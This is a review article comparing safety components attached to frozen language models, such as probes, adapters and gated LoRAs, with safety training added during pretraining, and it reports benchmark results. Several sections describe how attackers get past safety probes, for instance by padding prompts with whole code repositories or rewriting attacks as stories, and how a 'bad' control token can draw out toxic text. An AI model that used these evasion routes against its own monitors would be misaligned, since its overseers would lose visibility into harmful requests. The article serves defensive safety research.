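# Safety modules attached to finished AI models compared with components trained in from the start

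## What it means to attach a component or to train it in

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Its weights, the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, store what it has learned. Developers may want such a model to recognise harmful requests, hold certain values or lack a dangerous skill. They can train a separate component after the model is finished and leave the model's weights unchanged, which engineers often call "bolting on". Alternatively, they can change the model's own training so that the safety aim shapes its weights.

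Researchers and developers disagree about whether to attach safety components or train them in, and when. Some would attach everything after the model is finished. Some would shape the model from the start of training, and others only late in pretraining. Others would train removable modules together with the model and take them out when needed.

### The stages of training

Training starts from random weights. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a vast body of general text such as web pages, code and scientific papers. This produces a base model, which the textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes as generally not yet suited to specific practical uses. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant, usually through supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference tuning on pairs of better and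 worse answers, and reinforcement learning, which updates the model using a score for each attempt.

Midtraining comes between pretraining and posttraining. *OctoThinker* (2025) repeats a report that the term first appeared in an OpenAI job description in mid-2024. Liu, Neubig and Xiong note in *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) that it still has no standard definition. They use it for an intermediate phase that mixes specialised data, such as code, mathematics or instructions, into the general text. If the phase uses no general text, it is called continued pretraining.

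Pretraining uses far more data than the later stages. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Allen Institute for AI's open model family used up to 5.9 trillion tokens for pretraining, 100 billion for midtraining and another 50 or 100 billion to lengthen the text the model can handle. Post-training took about 45 billion tokens, less than one percent of the total, according to *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026). The largest model in *K2-Horizon* (2026), by the K2 Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, used 15.1 trillion tokens for pretraining and about 1.9 trillion for midtraining.

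Olmo 3's midtraining data included instructions and written-out reasoning, and K2-Horizon's included records of agents at work, in chat format. Current base models have therefore often been trained on a good deal of assistant behaviour before post-training begins, which makes the start of post-training a less clear dividing line.

### Weights, activations and two objectives

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention part, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward part, which works on each token's vector separately. Both parts add their results to the token's running vector, called the hidden state. These intermediate vectors are the model's activations. They vary with the input, while the model's weights are the same for every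 input. Freezing a model means holding its weights fixed while something else trains. Most attached modules work on the activations.

The contrast between attaching and training in is easy to state exactly. In their survey of modular networks, Pfeiffer, Ruder and colleagues (2023), in *Modular Deep Learning*, write θ for the shared weights of the model and φ for the weights of a module. Let L(θ, φ) be the loss on the module's task, for instance the error of a harm detector, and let θ* be the weights with which the model left its own training. An attached module solves

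minimise L(θ*, φ) over φ alone,

and joint training solves

minimise L(θ, φ) over θ and φ together.

The best joint solution cannot have a higher loss than the best attached one, because the joint search can also choose θ*. In practice, developers also want the model to keep writing well, so they minimise L_text(θ) + μL(θ, φ), where μ sets how much the safety task counts. If θ* was the best setting for text, the joint optimum does at least as well as the attached module on safety but no better on text, so any gain in safety may make the text worse.

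All this concerns ideal minima on one fixed loss. Actual training may not reach them, and a low loss on today's data doesn't guarantee that the loss will stay low under new attacks or after further training. Removing an attached module, however, is guaranteed to restore the original model unchanged.

Whether a component is attached or trained in depends less on when it is added than on whether the model adapts to it. Training uses gradients, which give the direction to change each weight to lower the loss. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fit small classifiers to the layers of image networks and block the gradient between classifier and network. Such a classifier can train while the network is still training without affecting it, so it is attached in the sense that matters for the two objectives.

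### How components connect to a transformer

An adapter is a small set of added weights that alters what the model computes. *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP* (Houlsby, Giurgiu et al., 2019) describes an early design that puts small extra layers inside each transformer layer. Each one reduces its input vector from d numbers to a much smaller number m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d numbers and adds it to the original input. This adds 2md + d + m weights. These weights start near zero, so at first the adapter passes its input through almost unchanged.

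LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, adds no layer at all. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, take an existing weight matrix W, freeze it, and train two thin matrices whose product they add to it:

W + BA, so that an input x gives Wx + BAx.

If W has d rows and k columns, then B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the original model.

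In the 7-billion-parameter model in *K2-Horizon*, for example, vectors have 4,096 entries and attention has 32 query heads of 128 entries each, so the matrix that computes the queries is 4,096 by 4,096 and has 16,777,216 weights. A rank-16 LoRA for this matrix has 4,096 × 16 = 65,536 weights in each of B and A, for a total of 131,072, or 0.78% of the number in the matrix. It needs so few because BA is restricted to shifting the output in at most 16 independent directions. How much a LoRA can learn under that restriction depends on the task.

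After training, a developer can add the LoRA update BA to the original weights W, and the merged model runs exactly as fast as the original. Subtracting BA restores the original weights. Once merged, a LoRA no longer looks like a separate part of the model, though it was trained as one.

A probe is simpler still. It takes a hidden state h and computes softmax(Vh + c), where V and c are its own weights and softmax turns scores into probabilities. A probe needs only 4,096 weights and one constant to answer a yes-or-no question about a vector of 4,096 entries. It reads the hidden state without changing it, so the model's output changes only if someone connects the probe's prediction to a filter.

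Side networks fall between probes and adapters. In ladder side-tuning, which Sung, Cho and Bansal introduced in *LST* (2022), a shrunken transformer runs beside the large frozen one. Each of its layers mixes the large model's activation at the same height, scaled down to fit, with the output of its own previous layer:

gate × (large model's activation) + (1 − gate) × (side network's previous output),

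with a learned gate between 0 and 1. *Ladder Up, Memory Down* (2025) treats the rungs of this ladder as a free choice. One can connect every layer, or only the large model's last layer to the small model's first. Since the side network sends nothing back into the large model, its training needs no gradients through the large model. An adapter inside the model does need them, even though the frozen weights they pass through never move.

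Memory modules add stored content. *N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* (2026) gives the general form as h′ = h + R(h, e(x)), where the input x selects stored vectors e(x) and a readout R determines how they enter the hidden state h. In Engram, which Cheng, Tian and colleagues describe in *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), the last few tokens determine addresses in a very large table. A gate compares the retrieved vectors with the hidden state and shrinks towards zero when the two do not match. Engram's table is trained together with the model. *NGM* (2026) instead builds its memory from a frozen model's own token vectors, with no training. In *Memory Layers at Scale* (2024), a table of learned keys and values replaces a feed-forward layer, so removing the table would leave the model missing a layer.

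### An example with two bits

Suppose every input consists of two bits, a and b, each set by an independent fair coin toss. Pretraining rewarded the model only for a, so its frozen feature is h = a, which contains no information about b. The safety label is b, so an input is harmful when b is 1.

Any module that reads only h gives one answer when h is 0 and one when h is 1. Whatever the two answers are, each matches b half the time, because b is independent of a. The accuracy is therefore ½ × ½ + ½ × ½ = ½. A larger module, more training data or randomized answers would not improve it. Alain and Bengio cite the general rule, which is called the data processing inequality. If Z depends on X only through Y, then Z cannot hold more information about X than Y does. Here Y is the feature h, which holds no information about b.

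Joint training avoids the limit because the safety error can now change θ. The feature can become the pair (a, b), from which the module reads b with 100% accuracy. This assumes that the feature has room for a second bit. If it doesn't, adding b means losing information about a. Access to the raw input also avoids the limit, so a separate guardrail model that reads the text directly can reach 100% too.

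Some adapters can also preserve b. A LoRA on the layer that discards b receives the input while it still contains b, and can pass b on with every original weight frozen. The 50% ceiling comes from the input a module receives, so a frozen model imposes it only on modules that come after b has been discarded.

Information can also be present but hard to use. Suppose the feature carries a and a bit c that is 1 when a and b differ. Then b follows exactly from a and c, but a linear probe, which can only draw a straight boundary, gets at most three of the four equally likely cases right, or 75%. A small nonlinear network gets all four right. Alain and Bengio illustrate the point with a photograph of a lion and the same sort of image written as a page of hexadecimal digits. The digits contain all the image's information, but a person could recognize the lion quickly enough to run only from the photograph.

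Real models may not resemble the toy model. A real model's hidden state has thousands of entries, and pretraining on general text rewards the model for tracking many things. Measurements are needed to tell whether the hidden state has lost any information relevant to safety.

### Four things a developer may want to install

"Safety" covers aims that require quite different things of a component. A detector reports whether an input or an output is harmful. A disposition is a tendency in the model's own behaviour, such as declining to help with a poisoning. A developer may also want the model to lack a capability, so that no prompt can get it to explain how to synthesise a pathogen. A control input is a setting that changes the model's behaviour during use, such as a dial for strictness.

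One attached system can supply three of these. At Apple, Krishna, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment*, keep a base model frozen and train small adapters on its activations. One adapter scores text as safe or unsafe, which makes it a detector. Another produces its own scores for the next token, and the system blends them with the base model's:

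softmax[λ × (base scores) + (1 − λ) × (adapter scores)].

The adapter's scores encode the disposition, and λ is the control input. At λ = 1 the output comes from the base model alone, and lower values give the adapter more weight. The detector can also set λ, so that the safety adapter affects the output only for inputs that look unsafe.

A module that leaves θ unchanged can suppress a capability but can't remove it from the base model, and anyone who holds the weights can run the model without the module. Suppression may be enough for a developer who serves the model from its own machines. But a developer who publishes the weights has to alter θ, by keeping certain data out of training, by training the model further to damage the skill, or by steering the knowledge during training into weights that can be deleted.

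The other three aims also differ from one another. A detector needs the relevant information to be readable somewhere, which is the two-bit problem. A disposition has to hold in situations that no training set covers. A control input can be outside the model, as λ is, or inside it, as with a "good" token that marks acceptable text. Such a token has an effect only if the model was trained with it. The right time to intervene may therefore be different for each of the four aims.

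### The range of timings

The possible starting points form a scale, with the frozen model at its far end.

| When the work starts | Weights that change | Example |
|---|---|---|
| First token of pretraining | The model's, and the module's if there is one | The Engram table of Cheng and colleagues |
| Partway through pretraining | The same | Code data from step 6,000 of about 61,000, in Liu and colleagues |
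| Midtraining | The same | Instruction data in Olmo 3 |
| Post-training | Usually the model's | Supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning |
| After training, model frozen | The module's only | A probe, a LoRA, a side network |

Liu and colleagues use the term "midtraining" even for their start at step 6,000, and they treat the starting time and the share of special data in the mix as separate variables. The distinction matters when comparing early and late interventions, because one that starts at the first token usually runs over far more data than one in post-training. If the early intervention works better, the cause may be its timing or the amount of data.

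A component's design is a separate variable from when it is added. *Improving language models by retrieving from trillions of tokens* (Borgeaud, Mensch and colleagues, 2021) describes RETRO, which looks up passages in a text database and feeds them to the model through extra attention layers. Developers usually train RETRO from scratch, but they can also add the same retrieval mechanism to a pretrained transformer. With a component like this, researchers can keep the design constant and vary only when they add it.

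## The case for attaching safety modules to a finished model

Supporters of attached modules argue that the modules can reuse what a capable language model already computes. To reply well, a model has to identify what the user is asking for, since someone who wants to poison a neighbour needs a different reply from someone whose dog has eaten poison. If the model's activations already contain that difference, a small module can read it from them, so a second large model isn't needed to work it out again from the text.

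The other argument is that an attached module is easier to update. Krishna and colleagues point out that a developer can update a separate guardrail model as soon as someone finds a new attack, or give each customer a different policy, but running the guardrail on every message takes extra compute. Safety training adds no compute when the model runs, but it mixes safety behaviour with everything else in the weights, so the developer has to retrain and redeploy the whole model to change a policy. It also tends to make the model worse at ordinary tasks, a loss that researchers call the alignment tax. Krishna and colleagues designed their Disentangled Safety Adapters to need about as little compute as a safety-trained model and to be as easy to replace as a separate guardrail.

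### Three guardrails on one frozen model

The Apple team built three guardrails that read activations the base model already produces while handling a message. The simplest is a linear probe on one layer, which the team chose after trying several. The next is a stack of bottleneck layers like those of Houlsby and colleagues, 32 numbers wide at the narrowest point, but it runs beside the model instead of inside it. It takes in the base model's activations at every layer and sends nothing back.

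The most elaborate guardrail is a ladder side network connected to the base model at every layer. Its vectors are one-sixteenth as wide as the base model's, and it has half as many attention heads. Before any safety training, the team trained it to imitate the base model's predictions on general text, which is called distillation.

Krishna and colleagues compared these with a small separate guardrail of 25 to 51 million parameters. It had the same dimensions as the ladder network and its training also began with distillation, but it could read only the text. They also trained a full-size guardrail, a copy of the base model with a LoRA for each task. Because the LoRA changes the copy's activations, the copy can't share computation with the model that is answering, so the total doubles. For the last baseline, they asked the base model whether the text was harmful.

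The table gives the AUC, the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen good one. Guessing gives 0.5. Each range covers four base models with 7 to 14 billion parameters.

| Detector | Hate speech (ToxiGen) | Unsafe prompts (AEGIS2.0) | Unsafe responses (BeaverTails) | Summaries with false claims (SummEdits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the base model | 0.85–0.98 | 0.76–0.87 | 0.57–0.86 | 0.62–0.78 |
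| Small separate guardrail | 0.92 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.89–0.90 | 0.59–0.62 |
| Linear probe | 0.96–0.98 | 0.88–0.92 | 0.85–0.91 | 0.62–0.83 |
| Bottleneck layers | 0.96–0.98 | 0.91–0.92 | 0.90–0.91 | 0.72–0.83 |
| Ladder side network | 0.98–0.99 | 0.93–0.94 | 0.92–0.93 | 0.88–0.90 |
| Full-size separate guardrail | 0.96–0.99 | 0.90–0.94 | 0.91–0.94 | 0.88–0.93 |

The SummEdits results are the best evidence for attaching safety modules to a finished model. The task requires a detector to compare a summary with its source document and notice a factual error. The small guardrail barely beat guessing, while the ladder network, at the same size, reached 0.88 to 0.90, so nearly all of the gain must come from access to the base model's activations. The gain was much smaller on the other three tasks, and a developer who only wants to catch unsafe prompts could do almost as well with a small separate model.

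A linear probe on Qwen2.5-7B's activations also distinguished harmful from harmless responses in BeaverTails better than the model did when asked directly, with an AUC of 0.90 against 0.57. How much a probe can detect will depend partly on the model's pretraining data.

A linear probe isn't always enough, though. On SummEdits with Mistral-7B, it scored 0.62, while the ladder network scored 0.90. The information was evidently in the model, but a linear boundary at one layer could not extract it.

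For a 500-token input to the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the ladder network added 0.77% to the number of arithmetic operations, the bottleneck layers 0.18% and the probe almost nothing. The ladder network added about 5% to the running time, in code that the team had not optimised for speed.

### Probes on Gemini

Google has put probes of this kind into its public products. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the Google DeepMind research behind them. The paper's probes read a layer halfway through Gemini 2.5 Flash and flag prompts that ask for help with cyberattacks. These prompts are hard to detect because a request to exploit a vulnerability looks a lot like a request to fix one. The training set held only 3,175 prompts. Running a probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much as having a language model classify the same prompt.

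The standard designs failed badly on long inputs. Training on long prompts cost 22 times as much as training on short ones, so the team trained on short prompts and tested on attacks padded with whole code repositories, in prompts of up to about a million tokens. A linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of these attacks, compared with 14% of short ones.

Averaging token scores can fail in a long prompt because the harmless tokens outweigh the attack. Suppose an attack contains 100 tokens that each score 5, every other token in the prompt scores −0.1, and the probe flags any prompt whose average is above zero. In a 200-token prompt, the average is (500 − 10) / 200 = 2.45, so the probe flags it. In a 900,000-token prompt, the same attack gives an average of (500 − 89,990) / 900,000, or about −0.1, so the probe misses it.

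An attention probe learns to weight some tokens more than others. But the weights have to add up to one, so hundreds of thousands of irrelevant tokens can still receive most of the weight. This probe missed 88% of the long attacks.

The team's first remedy, MultiMax, has several scoring heads. Each head takes the highest token score anywhere in the prompt, and the probe adds up these maximums. Padding can't lower a maximum, so the probe caught almost every long attack. But it also flagged 8% of harmless long prompts, because one harmless token among a million may happen to score high and raise the maximum. A version with 20 heads flagged 82%.

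The team selected a compromise design for further work. It computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and takes the highest average, so a single odd token counts for less and distant padding can't dilute an attack's score.

| Classifier | Harmless long prompts flagged | Long attacks missed | Attacks rewritten as stories, missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, averaged | 0.5% | 99.1% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
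| Attention probe | 0.0% | 87.9% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| MultiMax probe | 7.8% | 0.4% | 44.8% | 5.35% |
| Rolling-window probe (selected) | 1.2% | 3.0% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.2% | 1.3% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as classifier | 0.7% | 6.1% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

The weighted error covers nine test sets, including some not shown in the table. A false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are rare. Gemini 2.5 Flash still did slightly better than any probe by this measure, though the margins of error are wide.

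The gap was larger for attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had rewritten as stories: the selected probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues say that their methods do little against attackers who adapt to the defence.

They recommend using both kinds of classifier. The probe classifies a prompt alone when its score is very low or very high, and passes the rest to the language model. With about 8% of prompts passed on, the pair had a lower error than either had alone, though here too the margins overlap. According to *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), Anthropic's production-grade classifiers similarly combine external models with linear probes.

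### When the model underneath changes

A developer can replace a probe without changing the model, but updating the model can change how often the probe raises false alarms. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, set a probe's threshold so that it flagged 1% of harmless prompts. They then swapped the model for an updated public release without changing the probe or threshold. The false-alarm rate at least doubled in ten of 18 comparisons and fell by half or more in one. In the worst case, it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%.

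The AUC never changed by more than 0.0058. It depends only on how the probe ranks prompts, so an update that raises every score equally leaves it unchanged while pushing harmless prompts over the threshold. A team that tracked only the AUC would not notice these false positives until users complained.

The repair requires no new labels or retraining. Shire and Kim ran stored harmless prompts through the new model and reset the threshold, which brought the false-alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons from the first phase of their study. The argument from upkeep therefore mostly holds, provided that someone recalibrates the probe after every model update.

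### Changing what the model writes

A guardrail can block a message but can't write a better one, so the Apple system blends the base model's next-token scores with those of a second adapter. The base model's share of the blend is λ.

Suppose a user asks how to make a poison, and the reply can begin only with "Sure" or "Sorry". The base model scores "Sure" 3 and "Sorry" 1, while the safety adapter scores them 0 and 4.

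- At λ = 1 only the base scores count. The probability of "Sorry" is e¹ / (e³ + e¹), or 12%.
- At λ = 0.5 the blended scores are 1.5 for "Sure" and 2.5 for "Sorry". The probability of "Sorry" is 73%.
- At λ = 0 only the adapter counts, and the probability is 98%.

The two words are equally likely at λ = 2/3. Blending scores is different from averaging probabilities, which would give "Sorry" 55% at the halfway point. The blended probability of a word is proportional to

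(base probability)^λ × (adapter probability)^(1 − λ),

so for values of λ well inside the range, a word that either source rates as nearly impossible stays unlikely.

Using the same λ for every input would make the model more cautious about recipes and homework too. Krishna and colleagues therefore use the ladder guardrail to set λ, a method they call targeted alignment. λ stays at 1 for inputs classified as safe and otherwise drops to a value the developer chose.

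They tested it on Zephyr-7B, a chat model tuned to be helpful but given no explicit safety training. One adapter was an improved ladder network that learns corrections to the base scores. The other was a copy of the model's last two layers with a LoRA on the copy, which adds about 6% more computation. For comparison, they also trained an ordinary LoRA that was always on. All three were trained on the same preference data.

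| Model | Conversation (MT-Bench) | Knowledge (MMLU) | Help with harmful requests (StrongREJECT, lower is safer) | Safety under JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 7.07 | 51.20 | 0.58 | 15% |
| With ordinary LoRA | 6.37 | 45.99 | 0.04 | 66% |
| With targeted ladder network | 6.89 | 48.69 | 0.04 | 74% |
| With targeted copy of last layers | 7.07 | 50.15 | 0.11 | 55% |

The targeted ladder network cut the StrongREJECT score by 93% and, by the team's figures, kept 98% of MT-Bench performance. The ordinary LoRA made the same cut but kept only 90%. The two targeted modules together added less than 2% to the computation.

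Much of the 93% reduction in the StrongREJECT score comes from the classifier. When the ladder adapter acted on every input, the best setting reduced the score by only 45%, and giving the adapter more weight soon spoiled ordinary conversation. The adapter's weak writing matters less when the classifier restricts it to flagged inputs. StrongREJECT also gives low scores to answers that are merely useless, so some of the reduction may come from poor text instead of clear refusals. The method also depends on the classifier's accuracy. If the classifier flags a harmless input, the user gets the adapter's weaker prose, and if it misses a harmful one, the base model answers with no protection.

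### A gate inside the layers

*CLEAR* (2026) applies the same idea inside the model. It attaches a safety LoRA to some of the attention matrices of a frozen model and multiplies the LoRA's update by a number g between 0 and 1. For an input h, the layer computes

h′ = (W + g·ΔW)h,

where W is the frozen matrix and ΔW is the LoRA's update.

The model first processes the prompt with the LoRA switched off. A gate with 664,129 weights takes activations from three layers and outputs a value, g, that stays fixed for the whole reply. The gate and the LoRA train together while the base model stays frozen. The LoRA trains only on harmful prompts paired with safe replies, so only the gate prevents it from changing replies to harmless prompts in the same way.

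On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this reduced the attack success rate on HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, from 32.25% to 0.50%. An ordinary LoRA reduced it to zero, but the gated model kept more of the base model's mathematical ability. On GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, the base model scored 75.06% and the gated model 73.46%, while the ordinary LoRA and full fine-tuning both scored between 66% and 67%.

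Other behaviour did change somewhat. The gated model refused 4.8% of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, up from 2.8%. Its MMLU score fell by about three points, slightly more than with the ordinary LoRA. On the smaller Gemma-2-2B, refusals of harmless prompts doubled to 9.6%, and the GSM8K score fell by almost five points.

Tests on four sizes of Qwen2.5 suggest that gating works better on more capable models. The gate's AUC for telling harmful prompts from harmless ones rose from 0.78 with the 0.5B model to 0.96 with the 7B model. With the 7B model, the GSM8K score didn't change and the MMLU score barely changed. These results fit the claim that capable models already compute what a safety module needs, though four models from one family are weak evidence for a trend.

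In *CLEAR*, g never reaches exactly zero, so the LoRA always has some slight effect. *SafeRI* (2026), a system for models that handle images as well as text, uses a gate that is either open or closed and rechecks as the model writes. While the gate is closed, the next-token probabilities exactly match the frozen model's. Rechecking gives the system a chance to catch a reply that starts harmlessly and turns dangerous.

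### Detecting an error and correcting it

The main objection to attaching safety modules to a finished model is that being able to read a property from the model doesn't mean a module can change it. Much of the evidence comes from work on hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true.

Roy, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *Detection Without Correction*, trained probes on seven models, from 117 million to 7 billion parameters, to predict whether each model would answer a trivia question correctly. They then tried to fix the wrong answers by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden state as the model runs. Their vector was the difference between the average state before right answers and the average state before wrong ones. They tried six strengths in both directions on every model, and steering corrected none of the wrong answers.

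The result is striking but narrow, because Roy and colleagues steered at only one position, just before the first word of the answer, and at one layer at a time. Their probes were also weak, with AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73. In the five largest models, the probability the model gave its own answer was a better predictor than the probe. The probe's advantage is that it can give a warning before the model has written anything.

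A simpler reason to expect failure here is also that the steering vector was the same for every question. It may represent something like "this answer will be wrong", but it can't also encode the answer to each question. If the model never learned a fact, moving its hidden state along one fixed direction won't supply it. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026), a review of 116 works, separates errors in which the fact is unavailable from those in which the model ignores a reliable passage or lets an unsupported claim through, and the two kinds call for different remedies.

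But missing knowledge can't explain every failure. Liu (2026), in *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, studied medical exam questions that a model answered correctly in at least 60% of attempts but sometimes got wrong after long reasoning. A probe detected these errors with 71.6% accuracy, modestly better than the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. None of the 29 versions of steering changed the model's accuracy much.

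Liu traces this to overlap between the direction that marked these errors and a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones, which shared about 88% of the first. Steering along the shared part lowered accuracy by 12.1 percentage points. Erasing the error signal from the hidden state lowered it by 3.6 points, while erasing random directions did no harm. The signal seems to be entangled with the computation that produces answers, so steering strongly enough to have an effect also damages that computation.

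In contrast, the direction for refusal shared almost nothing with the general direction by Liu's measure, and steering along it changed the model's behaviour. This is a comparison of only two cases, but it suggests why safety modules may have an easier task than modules that correct facts.

Even a nearly perfect detector may not help much. In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu (2026) reports that a probe separated dangerous clinical cases from harmless ones with an AUC of 0.982, but the model's own answers missed many of the dangerous ones. The steering method with the clearest reported gain corrected 19 of the 79 hazards the model had missed, but made it miss 4 of the 65 it had caught.

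One experiment used a probe to correct models' errors as well as detect them. In *Legible Failures*, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026) gave models a list that paired names with tasks, added distracting text, and asked which task belonged to one of the names. When a model answered wrongly, a probe could often read the right task from its hidden state. They then pushed the hidden state away from the model's answer and towards the probe's. Accuracy rose in all eight models, by 16.8 percentage points on average. Random pushes of the same size corrected far fewer errors.

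This probe identified the answer itself, whereas the trivia probes predicted only whether an answer would be wrong. The prompt also contained the right task, so no outside information was needed. Still, the task is artificial, and the method made between 3% and 36% of the right answers wrong, depending on the model, because the probe sometimes misidentified them.

Adapters that alter outputs avoid most of this difficulty. The safety adapters from Apple and the LoRA in *CLEAR* learn from examples of good replies instead of reusing a probe's direction. Training adjusts their weights until the model's output changes as intended, so the detector only has to determine when they should act. Refusing is also easier than correcting an answer, because a suitable refusal to a request for poison doesn't need to include any chemistry.

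The same division of labour could help with hallucination. In *Hallucination as an Anomaly*, Nielsen, Cunegatti and colleagues (2026) apply a correction only where a detector finds that the hidden state looks abnormal, which leaves sound text alone. Their detector reaches an AUC of up to 0.99 on some benchmarks. But accurate detection helps only if the correction works, and evidence from trivia and medical questions suggests that correction is harder than detection.

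When correction fails, a system can decline to answer. In Liu's study, a probe was most useful for deciding which answers to withhold, although its AUC on new questions was only 0.61. Withholding answers makes the remaining ones more accurate but leaves more users without an answer, so Huang wants researchers to report accuracy separately from the share of questions answered.

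## The case for teaching preferences from the first token

Correcting a finished model is difficult partly because it has already learned the behaviour that someone now wants to change. For example, a model that imitates web text learns to write insults and give out people's phone numbers, because web text contains both. Post-training then has to suppress those habits. Supporters of early training argue that developers should teach a model what to imitate while it is still learning to write, so that it doesn't learn the unwanted behaviour in the first place.

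The idea in its current form comes from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues, 2023). An accompanying Alignment Forum post with the same title gives the name "Fresh Start Hypothesis" to the underlying claim that a model picks up good habits more easily than it gives up bad ones. The post acknowledges having no strong evidence for this, but cites findings that language models retain their training data while learning a new task, and that larger models retain it better. It is unclear whether size would still matter so much when the new training rewards forgetting.

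Korbak and colleagues want the model to read bad text and learn not to copy it. Deleting the text is the simplest way to keep a model from learning it, but they object that heavy filtering weakens models, which are already short of good data, and can amplify social biases.

### Labelling the training text

Their method needs a reward function, which here is a program that scores each segment of a document. A segment is a sentence of prose or a line of code. The team chose three tasks and an existing tool for each:

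- For toxicity, the reward is minus the probability that a sentence is toxic, according to a classifier named Detoxify.
- For personal data, it is minus the number of names, email addresses and similar items per character.
- For code, it is minus the number of violations per character of PEP8, the style guide for the Python language.

In conditional training, each segment gets a label in front of it, "good" if its reward reaches a threshold and "bad" if it doesn't. A labelled passage might look like this, with each bracketed word standing for a single special token:

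(good) The library opens at nine on Saturdays. (bad) Only a moron would turn up at eight.

The model then trains on the labelled text in the usual way. For a document with segments x₁ to xₙ and labels c₁ to cₙ, it maximises

log π(c₁, x₁, c₂, x₂, …, cₙ, xₙ),

where π is the probability that the model gives to the whole sequence. To generate text, the developer starts the model off with a "good" token.

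In his thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (Korbak, 2024), the paper's first author explains the effect with Bayes' rule. The model learns to approximate

p(text | good) ∝ p(text) × p(good | text).

Suppose that web pages continue the words "The new neighbours are" politely 70% of the time and with an insult 30% of the time, and that 7% of the polite continuations and 0.1% of the insults are labelled "good". Polite continuations labelled "good" are then 0.7 × 0.07 = 4.9% of all continuations, and insults labelled "good" are 0.3 × 0.001 = 0.03%. After a "good" token, the chance of an insult is therefore 0.03 / 4.93, or about 0.6%, compared with 30% for a model with standard pretraining.

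The low rates in this example are realistic. In the comments on the Alignment Forum post, its writers say they labeled only about the safest 5% of sentences "good". Most "bad" sentences were therefore harmless, but the models still tended to write toxic text after a "bad" token.

So the model can still write insults. Conditional training gives it a disposition and a control input, and anyone who can insert a "bad" token can use that input to elicit bad text. One suggestion in the same discussion was to delete the "bad" token before release, so that an attacker would have to rediscover it.

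### Five ways to use the reward

Korbak and colleagues compared conditional training with four other methods.

| Method | How it treats text with a low reward |
|---|---|
| Filtering | Drops documents with a low average reward and repeats the rest |
| Conditional training | Keeps the text and labels it "bad" |
| Unlikelihood training | Trains the model to give the text's tokens a lower probability |
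| Reward-weighted regression | Gives the text less weight in training |
| Advantage-weighted regression | Does the same, but compares the reward with a prediction from a small value head on the model |

Every model had 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, and trained on 3.32 billion tokens of general text or Python code. The team then had each model write 4,096 short texts with no prompt, scored them with the same tools that had supplied the rewards, and averaged the scores, with lower being better. The team also checked whether the models could still write by measuring how far their predictions were from those of GPT-3, a much larger model.

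Standard pretraining had a toxicity score of 0.0141, about thirteen times the 0.0011 for conditional training, whose score was still falling when training ended. Conditional training was also the only feedback method that no other beat on both measures at once on any of the three tasks.

Filtering came close and had the best score on code style, but it reduced capability the most on code and personal data. Korbak notes that the comparison is slightly unequal, because filtering worked on whole documents and labeling on single segments. The two weighted regressions lowered the scores only slightly and made the models noticeably less capable. Unlikelihood training worked well on toxicity and poorly on the other two tasks.

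Conditional training only slightly reduced performance on ordinary language tasks. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests that each model trained for separately, the toxicity models averaged 71.4 with conditional training and 72.1 with standard pretraining, a difference within the margin of error. Reward-weighted regression averaged 58.2. Programming performance dropped more. On HumanEval, which tests whether generated code works, only filtering matched standard pretraining, and only when the model had a hundred attempts at each problem.

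The team also attacked the models with prompts designed to draw out the unwanted text. InstructGPT, an early assistant model from OpenAI, wrote the prompts over ten rounds, building on those that had worked best. Conditional training kept the average score on toxicity and personal data up to ten times lower than standard pretraining did, but the scores of all the models rose with each round and showed no sign of levelling off.

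The labels made leaks of personal data rarer on average but did not limit how bad the worst ones were. A list of made-up email addresses drew a score of 0.058 from the conditional model, higher than the 0.036 that the standard model gave on its worst prompt listed in the paper. The worst cases did improve on toxicity, where each model's worst listed prompt drew an average score of 0.96 from the standard model and 0.16 from the conditional one.

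### Feedback for the last half or the last tenth

These results show that feedback during pretraining is better than no feedback, which few people would dispute. To test whether it should start early, Korbak and colleagues took models from partway through standard pretraining and used feedback only for the remaining tokens. The late runs saw the same text in the same order. The scores on personal data were:

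| Start of feedback | Tokens with feedback | Score |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 3.32 billion | 0.0013 |
| Halfway through | 1.66 billion | 0.0018 |
| After 90% of the tokens | About 330 million | 0.0023 |

The paper's text gives 3.3 billion tokens for the last run, but that would be the entire training budget. Its design leaves about 330 million tokens for that run, and its captions give the same number.

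Starting at the first token gave the best score. The paper describes this as two to three times more effective than the shortest run, though the scores in the table differ by a factor of about 1.8. The difference was larger under attack. On personal data, the early model took ten rounds of attacks to reach the score that a late model reached after one.

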